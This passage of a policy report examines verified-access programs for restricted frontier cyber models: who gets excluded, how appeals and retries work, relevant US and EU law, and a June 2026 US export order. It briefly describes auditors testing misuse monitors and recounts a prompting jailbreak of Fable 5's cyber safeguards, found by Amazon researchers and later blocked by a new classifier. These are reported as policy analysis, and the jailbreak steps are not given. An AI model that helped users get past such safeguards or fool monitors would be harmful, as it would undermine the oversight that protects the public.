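For a more direct test, the auditor could simulate misuse from approved accounts against practice systems, then count how many attempts the monitors flag and measure how long a person takes to respond. The provider could give the auditor the full record and publish the detection rate for each tier. It shouldn't publish the details of each attempt, because attackers could learn which patterns go undetected.

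## Which legitimate defenders are kept out?

Even with a provider's complete records, an auditor would know almost nothing about the defenders who never applied. Suppose 1,000 legitimate defenders could make good use of a restricted model. The program's rules bar 150 of them, 400 never apply, and 100 give up partway because of the cost or the wait. The provider wrongly rejects 15 of the 350 who finish. It can report that it approves 96% of completed applications, although only about a third of the 1,000 defenders got access.

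These numbers are invented, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the figures needed to replace them. But both publish rules that indicate who the first 150 are likely to be.

### Defenders the rules exclude

| Group | Rule | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers and bug hunters | Both companies restrict individual applicants to the defensive tier | Defense Access or Daybreak Blue |
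| New testing firms without a recognized credential | Anthropic wants a business registration at least a year old | Defense Access |
| People without a current, physical government photo ID | Anthropic accepts no other kind for individuals | Public models |
| People in unsupported countries | The companies don't offer their services there | Open-weight models |
| Firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers | Anthropic is more cautious about approving them | Depends on the case |
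| Biologists without an institution | The biology programs admit organizations | Public models with biology filters |

Volunteer maintainers aren't in the table, because they can apply as individuals.

Anthropic restricts individuals regardless of skill. A bug hunter with a long record of reported flaws can get no higher tier than a newcomer with a passport, and at that tier the safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 test tasks described earlier. Registering a company doesn't necessarily help, because Anthropic asks small testing firms for at least two certified testers. A one-person firm would instead need a credential that Anthropic accepts from established firms, such as a recent CVE credit, a testing accreditation or full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

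In October, Anthropic published its reasons for turning organizations away. It may reject an applicant whose main business is outside defense or whose work it can't confirm. It may also reject an applicant if someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic sees a higher risk that firms serving mainly military, intelligence or police customers will pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. By December, the company had removed this list from its guide. The policy may not have changed, but new applicants have less information about why they might be rejected.

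Because of the caution about customers, a private firm that tests a government's systems may face extra doubts, even though Anthropic's guide lists what that government's own red team should submit for Red Team Access.

OpenAI considers identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favors a company whose fixes reach thousands of customers over a town's only network administrator.

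OpenAI has a separate route for government work. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* allows contractors and security vendors to use that route only to support an approved government purpose, and prohibits anyone from using it for offensive operations.

### Where a defender lives

Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* reports that many of the 800 million are children whose births were never registered, so the figure is a poor guide to how many defenders lack an ID. A defender more likely to be kept out is a displaced researcher whose passport has expired, since Anthropic rejects expired documents.

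OpenAI lists the countries where it offers its API, the interface through which software uses its models, and treats every other country as unsupported. Poverty alone doesn't keep a country off the list, which includes Afghanistan and Bangladesh. However, OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, and its guide doesn't name the regions left out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says the company also blocks people who use payment methods from outside its supported countries. A researcher who emigrated from an unsupported country but still uses a bank card from home could therefore lose access.

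Anthropic also restricts access based on who owns a company. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars firms that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the firm operates and covers the public models too. Anthropic's reason is that authoritarian governments can force such firms to share data or help intelligence services. A Singapore company that protects local clinics would be excluded if a Chinese parent company owned 60% of it.

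The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects access to become much more unequal between countries. He is most concerned about middle powers, which have substantial economies but no frontier AI developer of their own. He sees three pressures against them:

- **Security.** Developers hold back dangerous abilities. They also want to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.
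- **Computing power.** Every new user takes up scarce chips, so a provider gains less from entering a foreign market than a seller of ordinary software would.
- **The US government.** Once it controls who gets a model, it could use that control as leverage in trade talks or other disputes.

Leicht wrote when nearly all the known Mythos partners were American companies. The third pressure appeared in June, when a US order cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders protested. But access has also widened since then. Glasswing has expanded to more than 15 countries, and Anthropic's verification program takes applications from individuals with IDs from most countries.

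Defenders without frontier access can still use open-weight models a few months later. Leicht replies that a defender needs the best model because attackers and economic rivals may have it. Whether attackers have a better model depends on who they are. A criminal gang running GLM-5.3 has no lead over a hospital running the same model, but a state agency with a frontier model does.

Leicht suggests that US allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centers in return for a contractual guarantee of access. If a company broke the promise, the country could cut off power to its expensive data center. This might work for a country with energy to spare, but would do little for one that already has power cuts.

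### Cost, delay and mistakes

Many defenders who meet the written rules still have to spend money or time they don't have. A volunteer maintainer needs a paid plan from either company, and OpenAI also requires a physical security key. The TrustKey T110 and T120 don't currently qualify. Individual applicants must also turn on OpenAI's extra account security, which isn't available for employer-managed accounts. An engineer whose employer hasn't joined the program would therefore need a personal account, and the employer may not allow company code on it.

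An organization such as a small water utility might have no one who can replace software keys every week, manage separate workspaces and prepare an application. New applicants also wait longer than existing Glasswing members, who move into Anthropic's Specialized Access tier without another approval for current models. Anthropic has no target time for reviewing new applications.

Users of OpenAI's forum describe what look like mistakes. Alenezi, a certified bug hunter who works on systems whose owners have authorized testing, wrote in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that the ID check kept failing and starting over. Another user in the same thread had trouble on Windows and Android but succeeded on an Apple device. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes a user who lost access because a paid plan had lapsed, then got stuck when trying to verify again. In *"Trusted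 Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported passing the identity check but still being ineligible, with no explanation.

These are the users' own versions of events, and OpenAI may have had good reasons it didn't disclose. We also can't estimate the error rate from a few posts by people who found the program, applied, and knew where to complain.

### People who don't apply

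Some defenders stay out by choice, including the researchers mentioned earlier who won't give their legal names and the firms whose clients won't allow data retention. OpenAI's contract gives organizations another reason to stay out. A customer must cover the costs of third-party claims that arise when someone uses its credentials in breach of the program's terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A hospital's lawyer might reasonably refuse to sign, even if the security team wanted the model.

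Others may assume the program isn't for them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 early participants. Eight were banks or investment firms, and the rest were technology and security companies. None was a hospital, utility or local government, although OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that many organizations have no security team on duty on a Friday night. OpenAI has since offered subsidized access to local governments and infrastructure operators, but these organizations still have to hear about it and find someone to apply.

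A defender who doesn't apply for verification isn't always worse off. Anthropic says its public models can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. A maintainer who needs help only with these tasks would gain little by applying.

### Approval without use

A provider can approve someone whose own employer then prevents them from starting. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines this problem in universities. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms, all dating from September 19, 2026, of 15 programs that give researchers access to AI models or computing. Lavinda included ten that offered frontier models or computing meant for AI, were open to academic or nonprofit researchers, published their terms, and were taking applications or planned to. AI developers ran six of the ten, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

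Two separate AI-assisted passes then classified each program with the same ten-part codebook. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements at the application stage, but both passes found only three across all ten programs. The terms were vaguer about what happens after approval:

| Question | Programs, first pass | Programs, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Do the terms leave out how long access lasts? | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
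| Do they leave out who is liable for use? | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Does the program report no measure of use or results? | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Is there no clear path from award to intended use without further action by the institution? | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last row sounds worse than it is, because it includes programs marked "possible" or "unclear". Only one program had a definite gap between the award and its use, and only in the first pass. The passes agreed on just five of the ten programs for this question, while chance alone would have produced agreement on about three. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect:

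κ = (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.28

We can conclude that the terms are often unclear, but not that most awards go unused. Most of the ten programs also give out ordinary seats, credits or computing time, so they are better evidence about universities than about access to restricted models.

Lavinda also traced one case at a US university. A provider had awarded Lavinda a workspace with 25 seats, but the university told staff to consult its technology office before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. The system created a ticket, but nobody had given a substantive answer 18 days later, and there was still no reply when the paper appeared.

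This case shows that a researcher can follow the rules and still get stuck, but not how often that happens. Lavinda was both the applicant and the investigator, and the university may have been reviewing the request internally. The same thing could easily happen in a hospital, where Anthropic might approve the security team while the privacy office is still deciding whether the team may use the model.

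Delays also matter because some approvals expire. In Lavinda's data, access through Anthropic's life-sciences program lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work. If the clock starts at approval, an 18-day wait uses up about a tenth of the shorter term. Lavinda recommends that programs report how many awards lead to actual use and how long that takes, and that universities name who decides.

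### Biologists outside the programs

In June, an anonymous biologist complained in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, that Fable 5 blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic has since revised the filter to let more of these questions through, but an independent virologist still cannot apply as an individual.

The biologist also objected that outsiders can't inspect the tests Anthropic uses to justify its restrictions. The biologist had found a question about a human organ in one of the company's public biology benchmarks that appeared to use data from mice. Errors in a public test of data analysis don't show that the private tests of dangerous skills are wrong, and publishing the private tests in full could help attackers. But excluded scientists are being asked to accept a restriction based on evidence they can't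 check. Anthropic could let independent biologists review the private tests and publish their verdict.

### Why exclusion affects everyone

Criminals who want money can often choose among many victims. Suppose a gang has time to attack 20 of a region's 200 hospitals each year, so each faces a 10% risk. An access program then makes 100 of them too hard to attack. If the gang switches to the 100 excluded hospitals, it still attacks 20 a year, and the risk to each excluded hospital rises to 20%. The protected hospitals are safer, but they may have to take in patients from the others.

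In the earlier calculations of when a restriction is worthwhile, the benefit grew in proportion to the share of protection the program covered. That overstates the benefit if attackers can move to what the program doesn't cover.

Excluding even a few software maintainers can put many programs at risk, because programs are built from shared libraries. Suppose 95% of maintainers have access to a strong model, and a company uses 100 libraries with different maintainers. If each maintainer's access is independent of the others', the chance that all 100 have it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Raising the share to 99% increases that chance to about 37%. A library whose maintainer lacks access isn't necessarily unsafe, since others can scan its public code, but someone still has to accept and release any fix.

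The person defending widely used software may be a single volunteer. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. The attacker had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's overworked volunteer maintainer by helping with the project.

More people looking for flaws can leave maintainers worse off. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported that AI-written reports were flooding maintainers, and that several bug bounty programs had shut down or banned such reports. *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026) reported that some maintainers had stopped accepting AI-generated security reports by October. Risky Bulletin also reported that organizations with Mythos generally checked their findings before submitting them, while many bounty hunters did not. Restricting access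 to models that can confirm a flaw may contribute to this problem. An independent researcher can use a public model to find a suspected flaw, but may be unable to produce the working demonstration that would persuade a maintainer to read the report.

### Ways to include more defenders

Claude Security already gives companies a restricted model's results without giving them access to the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access carries the most risk, because an attacker can steer the model. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

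Claude Security suits a hospital with little security expertise, since the staff don't have to learn to run the model. It wouldn't help a bug hunter, because it scans only code the customer owns and requires an Enterprise plan. A code scanner also can't examine the malware on an infected computer.

Funding helps people who qualify but can't pay. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for open-source security, beginning with a few large grants. The first recipients of OpenAI's $10 million in credits were four security companies: Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Large grants are easier to supervise and may protect many projects at once, but they leave volunteers dependent on an intermediary. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers as well.

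Credits also can't pay for a maintainer's time. Anthropic had donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations through Glasswing. A few paid days a week might help a maintainer with hundreds of unread reports more than a stronger model would.

Providers could also accept different evidence. A maintainer could prove control of a project by publishing a code that the provider supplies, as website owners do to prove they control a domain. An independent researcher could submit reports of several vulnerabilities that maintainers had confirmed and fixed. Such evidence would not be enough on its own, since the XZ Utils attacker had a record of useful contributions. But it is at least as informative as the self-description individuals submit now, and providers could require it in addition to an ID.

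Trusted organizations could sponsor people they know. An open-source foundation, for example, could vouch for maintainers and supervise their work in a shared workspace. Under current terms, OpenAI allows a customer to give access only to its own personnel, and the foundation would face unlimited liability if the maintainers broke the rules. If it sponsored 200 volunteers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $5 million claim, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, and a single claim could bankrupt a small foundation. Sponsorship would probably work only if the provider capped the liability or paid for insurance.

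Defenders also need a faster route during an attack. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days, but a hospital with ransomware spreading through its network may need help within the hour. Neither company's applicant guide describes an emergency procedure. The hospital could hire a security firm already approved for client work, if one is available. Otherwise, once a national cybersecurity agency confirms the attack, a provider could grant 72 hours of defensive access with data retention switched on. An attacker might fake an emergency, so the agency should call the hospital back on a number it already has. Hospitals could also verify their identity and choose an administrator in advance, so that only the attack would need to be confirmed.

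## What can a refused user do about it?

A provider that wrongly refuses a defender can correct the mistake by letting the defender reapply or by hearing an appeal. Reapplying leads to a new decision on new evidence, while in an appeal someone checks whether the original decision was right. Reapplying helps a maintainer who forgot to attach a certificate, but it does little for one whose evidence was already good, because the same evidence may well get the same result. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly offer reapplication.

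### Three kinds of complaint

The remedy depends on what went wrong. Some users fail the identity check even though their documents are genuine. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, Chenchaohsun described trying to verify an organization with OpenAI, outside the cyber program, using a Taiwanese national ID. The developer suspected a mismatch because the ID was in Chinese and the account was in English. Chenchaohsun then changed the account name to match an English-language passport, but the page didn't allow another attempt and support staff couldn't reset it.

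The developer planned to open a new account instead. That could have made things worse, because OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits each person to one verified account or organization and warns that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access. An employee with the authority to compare the ID with the passport could probably have resolved the case in minutes.

Other applicants prove who they are but fail to convince the provider that their work qualifies. Suppose a firm tests the security of medical devices, and a reviewer mistakes it for a device manufacturer with no offensive security team. The firm needs to know which requirement it failed, and it needs someone who understands security testing to reread its evidence.

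An approved user whose request is blocked has a more urgent problem, since they may be in the middle of a job. The cause is often a wrong setting, but it can also be a fault on the provider's side. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reported that Claude sometimes failed to recognize approved cyber exemptions when customers used it through the API. OpenAI tells approved users to send Support the request ID, the time and the exact error message, and to leave out exploit targets and confidential data unless OpenAI requests them through an approved channel. Leaving these out protects clients, but the support agent may then lack the details needed to tell whether the work was authorized.

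### Reapplying and appealing in December 2026

Anthropic lets refused applicants keep any lower tier they qualified for and reapply after seven days. It recommends reapplying if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, so a Red Team applicant who succeeds on the second try would wait about five weeks in total. As recently as early October, it aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days.

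In July, Anthropic had a separate appeals process for the program. It wrote in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and linked to a form for reports and appeals. The current guide for applicants has no section on appeals. Anthropic still allows users who fail an identity check several attempts, then offers a help form.

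Users who lose their whole account have a clearer way to appeal than users refused only cyber access. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to an appeal form and lets members of a suspended organization request a review. It gives no deadline and warns that replies are slower than usual.

These appeals uncover mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals between January and June. About 11% of the appeals (42,000) succeeded. We can't apply that rate to the cyber program, because the bans covered everything from policy violations to accounts opened in unsupported countries. But the successful appeals are a good reason to have someone review contested refusals.

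OpenAI used to rule out appeals. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, someone signing as "Smith" told a user that cyber verification "does not support retries or appeals". Smith was writing for OpenAI's support team, because Chenchaohsun addressed the same signer as OpenAI Support and Smith could look up users' support cases. OpenAI published almost the same sentence in a help article in August, so the reply reflected company policy.

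OpenAI has since relaxed part of that policy. By late November it had removed the sentence, and users can now try again if the verification page offers another attempt. Support still can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. In its guide to verifying organizations, OpenAI says it will explain any available retry or appeal in the notice or the product, but it doesn't guarantee either. It also gives no target time for a decision.

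Retrying can get a user approved when the fault is technical. The user who received Smith's reply reported that a coworker on the same team was approved after a few attempts on different devices.

### When a provider withdraws access

Losing access can do more harm than being refused at the start, because the user may already have promised work to clients. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a policy violation. Even without a violation, OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or its business, including ending access without a refund. But it can also ask for more documents or impose new conditions, which may resolve its doubts about a user without ending their access.

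OpenAI's technical fault in August left some approved users with no way to regain access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several people reported that Daybreak Blue had disappeared around August 19. OpenAI told them to verify again. One user, who had used the program for more than a month, did so and was found ineligible. Support confirmed that the technical issue had caused the original loss but said it could not restore the earlier approval. Another user failed verification three times and could then no longer start the process.

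These cases were reported by the users themselves, and the new decisions may have been correct. OpenAI hasn't explained the fault in detail, so OpenAI may have mistakenly approved people who never qualified. Even so, users who had done nothing wrong needed to know whether they had failed a real requirement or run into another bug.

The written instructions were sometimes inconsistent too. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reported that OpenAI's removal email said to contact Support about errors, but Support replied that the matter was outside its control.

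### What a fair appeal would include

A second chance to upload a passport isn't a full appeal. A fair appeal needs six things, and neither company promises all of them.

| Element | What it means | Anthropic's cyber program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The user promptly learns of the decision | Yes, by email | Yes, though some users reported losing access in August without a message |
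| Reasons | The user learns which requirement they failed | Not promised | For lapsed plans and security settings, but not for identity checks |
| Correction | The user can fix missing or wrong information | Yes, by reapplying | Sometimes |
| New reviewer | Someone who didn't make the decision can change it | Not promised | Not promised; Support can't do it |
| Deadline | The user knows when the appeal will end | Targets for most applications, none for appeals | None |
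| Interim access | The user can keep working if delay would do harm | A lower tier while Anthropic reviews a higher one | Not promised |

Google DeepMind tells organizations to apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team. It promises to respond to eligible partners who meet its criteria "as soon as we can". A refused organization's most practical option is probably to ask that team why it was refused.

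Interim access is the hardest part to get right. If a provider sees that an approved account is being used to attack a hospital, it should suspend the account at once and hear the user's side afterward. If a user has lost a security key, letting them keep access for a few days with data retention switched on would carry much less risk. A provider could also let a suspended team keep its defensive tools while investigating a dispute about offensive ones.

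### When the US government takes part

The US Constitution requires due process from the government, not from private companies, so it doesn't give rejected customers a right to a hearing. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that the government must provide fair procedures when it deprives someone of life, liberty or property. Some laws do bind private companies, such as the federal law that forbids them to refuse a contract because of race. But no general US law requires an AI company to explain why it turned down a penetration tester.

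Specialized Access is a harder case because Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. If a firm that tests power grids were refused and sued the government, it would first have to show that the government was responsible for the decision. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that this requires coercion, or encouragement so significant that the private decision counts as the government's own. The firm could probably meet that standard if an agency had vetoed its application, but probably not if the agency had only answered Anthropic's questions.

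The firm would also need a protected interest, which under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) means a legitimate claim of entitlement to the benefit, not just a hope of getting it. Mark and Scher raise a similar issue about licenses for AI developers and advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A new applicant to a discretionary program has a weak claim. A firm with a contract and working access has a somewhat stronger one, although Anthropic's right to withdraw access weakens it.

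If the firm cleared both hurdles, a court would decide how much process it was due by using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits. The Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to give him an evidentiary hearing before it stopped the payments, partly because he could respond in writing and have a full hearing later. Courts weigh three factors:

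- **The private interest.** The grid tester could lose contracts, but it might still have Red Team Access for other work.
- **The risk of error, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it.** If an agency had confused the firm with a company of a similar name, a short summary of the evidence and a chance to reply would catch the mistake cheaply. A courtroom-style hearing might add little.
- **The government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure.** The government has strong reasons to keep attackers away from power grids and to protect its intelligence sources.

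On these facts, a court would probably require notice, an unclassified summary and a chance to respond in writing, but would be unlikely to order interim access to the model. The best precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Citing national security, the president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. But Ralls already owned the projects, whereas a refused applicant has never had Specialized Access.

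### European rules

Individuals in the European Union may have stronger rights, even against a private company. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, limits a company's use of software alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

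It is unsettled whether being refused access to a model is significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A freelance bug hunter who loses most of their income because of a failed identity check has a stronger case than a hobbyist. If a person at the AI company genuinely reviews each application, the decision isn't fully automated and Article 22 doesn't apply.

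Using an outside vendor doesn't necessarily exempt the company from the rule. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency had itself made an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender relied on heavily. A court could reason similarly about Persona if an AI company always followed its results, but no ruling has yet settled this for model access.

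The GDPR also gives people rights to see their personal data and correct inaccuracies, whether or not software made the decision. These rights suit one common complaint. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user asked OpenAI to check whether the "failed" status in its records matched Persona's final result. A European user could request both records and, if they differed, ask OpenAI to correct its own. OpenAI might still refuse access for other reasons. A company that is refused access can't use the GDPR this way, because the law protects people's data.

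The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers a more formal complaints process, but it fits these cases less well. It requires online platforms above a certain size to give reasons when they suspend users over illegal content or breaches of their terms. Users have at least six months to complain, and the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone. But the act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a security team's conversation with a model is private. Anthropic says that only certain features of Claude.ai fall under the act. A failed passport check also isn't a decision about content. A user suspended over their prompts would have a better argument, but it is unclear how far the act covers private use of a model.

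### Lessons from lenders and pathogen laboratories

US lenders routinely explain refusals, even though they also have to worry about fraud. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't simply cite its internal policy or a low score.

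If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. AI companies could divide the work the same way. OpenAI would explain which part of its decision depended on Persona's result, and Persona would correct any mistakes in its own records. But credit law doesn't give applicants an independent reviewer or require the lender to give them a loan while they wait.

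The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who can handle dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, is closer to the risks that worry AI companies. The FBI checks each person against published grounds for exclusion, such as certain criminal convictions. Someone denied approval has 180 days to appeal in writing, and a laboratory denied registration has 30. The government can consider evidence without showing it to the applicant if disclosure could harm national security or a police investigation. Appealing doesn't give an applicant access, because nobody can handle the pathogens without approval.

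If a program that controls access to anthrax can hear appeals, an AI company can hardly argue that its models are too dangerous to allow them. The stronger practical objection is that AI companies may receive many more applications. They could handle most cases at low cost by having support staff fix document errors and reserving specialist reviewers for disputes about a person's work.

### Giving reasons without helping impostors

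The strongest objection to giving reasons is that impostors can learn from them what to fake. If a provider tells an impostor that their device matched a banned account, the impostor will use a different device next time. The FBI can reveal its grounds for exclusion more safely, because knowing them doesn't help an applicant erase a conviction.

But withholding the reason for a refusal gives less protection than it seems to if impostors can keep reapplying. Suppose one of eight details in an application gave an impostor away. If the impostor isn't told which and changes one detail at a time, they need 4.5 further attempts on average, compared with one if they are told. At one attempt a week, withholding the reason delays them by about three and a half weeks. An honest applicant with one wrong detail faces the same search, and may give up sooner because they have work to do. The provider can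 slow impostors more effectively by looking for suspicious patterns across repeated applications.

Providers can give partial reasons for a refusal. They can safely name an expired passport, a wrong registration number or a missing certificate, since the published requirements already cover these. If they see signs of fraud, they could say only that they had doubts about the applicant's identity. US credit law similarly lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how long would have been enough.

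Some honest applicants still won't be able to answer such a vague reason. An independent reviewer with security clearance could examine the full file, question the provider and reverse the decision without revealing the evidence. British courts do something related in some national security cases, where a "special advocate" sees secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns. Once advocates have seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation. A reviewer of AI access could reduce this problem by asking every applicant a broad set of questions before opening the secret file.

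A reviewer may also let an attacker in on appeal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review costs $5,000 and one appeal in five corrects a mistake that would have cost an honest applicant $50,000. The average appeal is then worth $10,000, or $5,000 after subtracting the cost of the review. If an attacker with Specialized Access would do $20 million of damage, appeals do more harm than good once the reviewer admits more than one attacker per 4,000 appeals. If an attacker with Defense Access would do $200,000 of damage, the limit is one per 40 appeals.

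Providers can therefore be more generous with appeals for defensive access. In a doubtful case, the reviewer could approve Defense Access for 30 days with data retention on, then use the applicant's conduct as further evidence.

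## Should companies or governments choose who gets access?

An appeal to Anthropic or OpenAI can succeed only if the company is free to grant access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and for more than two weeks no customer of any nationality could use Fable 5.

### How a rule about foreigners became a ban for everyone

Soon after Fable 5's public release on June 9, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass its cyber safeguards through prompting. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the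 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic get a license before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

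The order applied within the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the government treats this as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad.

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address or a payment card doesn't show citizenship. Even a passport wouldn't have settled every case, because US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic may never have dealt with the individual users of a business account.

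The order also did not allow for mistakes. Suppose Fable had 100 million users, half of them foreign persons, and Anthropic's check caught 99.9% of the foreign users. It would still have let in 50,000 people whom the order barred. A verified-access program can tolerate some errors, but Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off access for everyone.

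| From | Rule in force | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic's own | Public, with filters | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | License for every foreign person | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Same, but named partners exempt for Mythos 5 | No customers | A set of US organizations |
| July 1 | No license | Public, with a stricter filter | A set of US organizations, others under discussion |

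On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This was also an identity rule, but Anthropic could apply it at once because it only had to check an organization's name against a list. Fable stayed off because it was meant for the general public, and nobody could draw up such a list for it.

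Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it conceded that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The government, which had first restricted access by nationality, accepted this stricter filter on all users instead and lifted the controls on June 30. Access to Fable returned the next day. Glasswing's international partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

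Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let Americans keep access if the government issued a similar order. They would also make the next order easier to issue, because only foreigners would lose access and fewer American companies would complain.

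### The government's reasons

Lutnick feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published in the Miami Herald. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic's side disputes this and says it told the government about the launch several times beforehand and received explicit approval.

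The distrust had started earlier, over who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House first threatened export controls over this partner, while a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the partner's access without any threat.

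Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Good evidence of this would make officials' haste easier to understand, but they haven't published any.

The government thus had two worries: that the wrong organization might get Mythos, and that anyone might get past Fable's filters. Banning all foreigners is a poor way to address either. Removing the suspect partner would address the first, and Anthropic had already done that. A ban would not stop an American criminal from jailbreaking Fable, and a Chinese officer could do the same through an American's account.

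### Anthropic's defense and the open letter

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and all eight other models Anthropic listed could do the same, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

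Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, also read the report and told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask. Anthropic had shown her the report, so she isn't fully independent, though anyone else who has it can check her description. If she and Anthropic are right, Commey's argument that a restriction delays only people without a substitute applies here, because nearly everyone had one.

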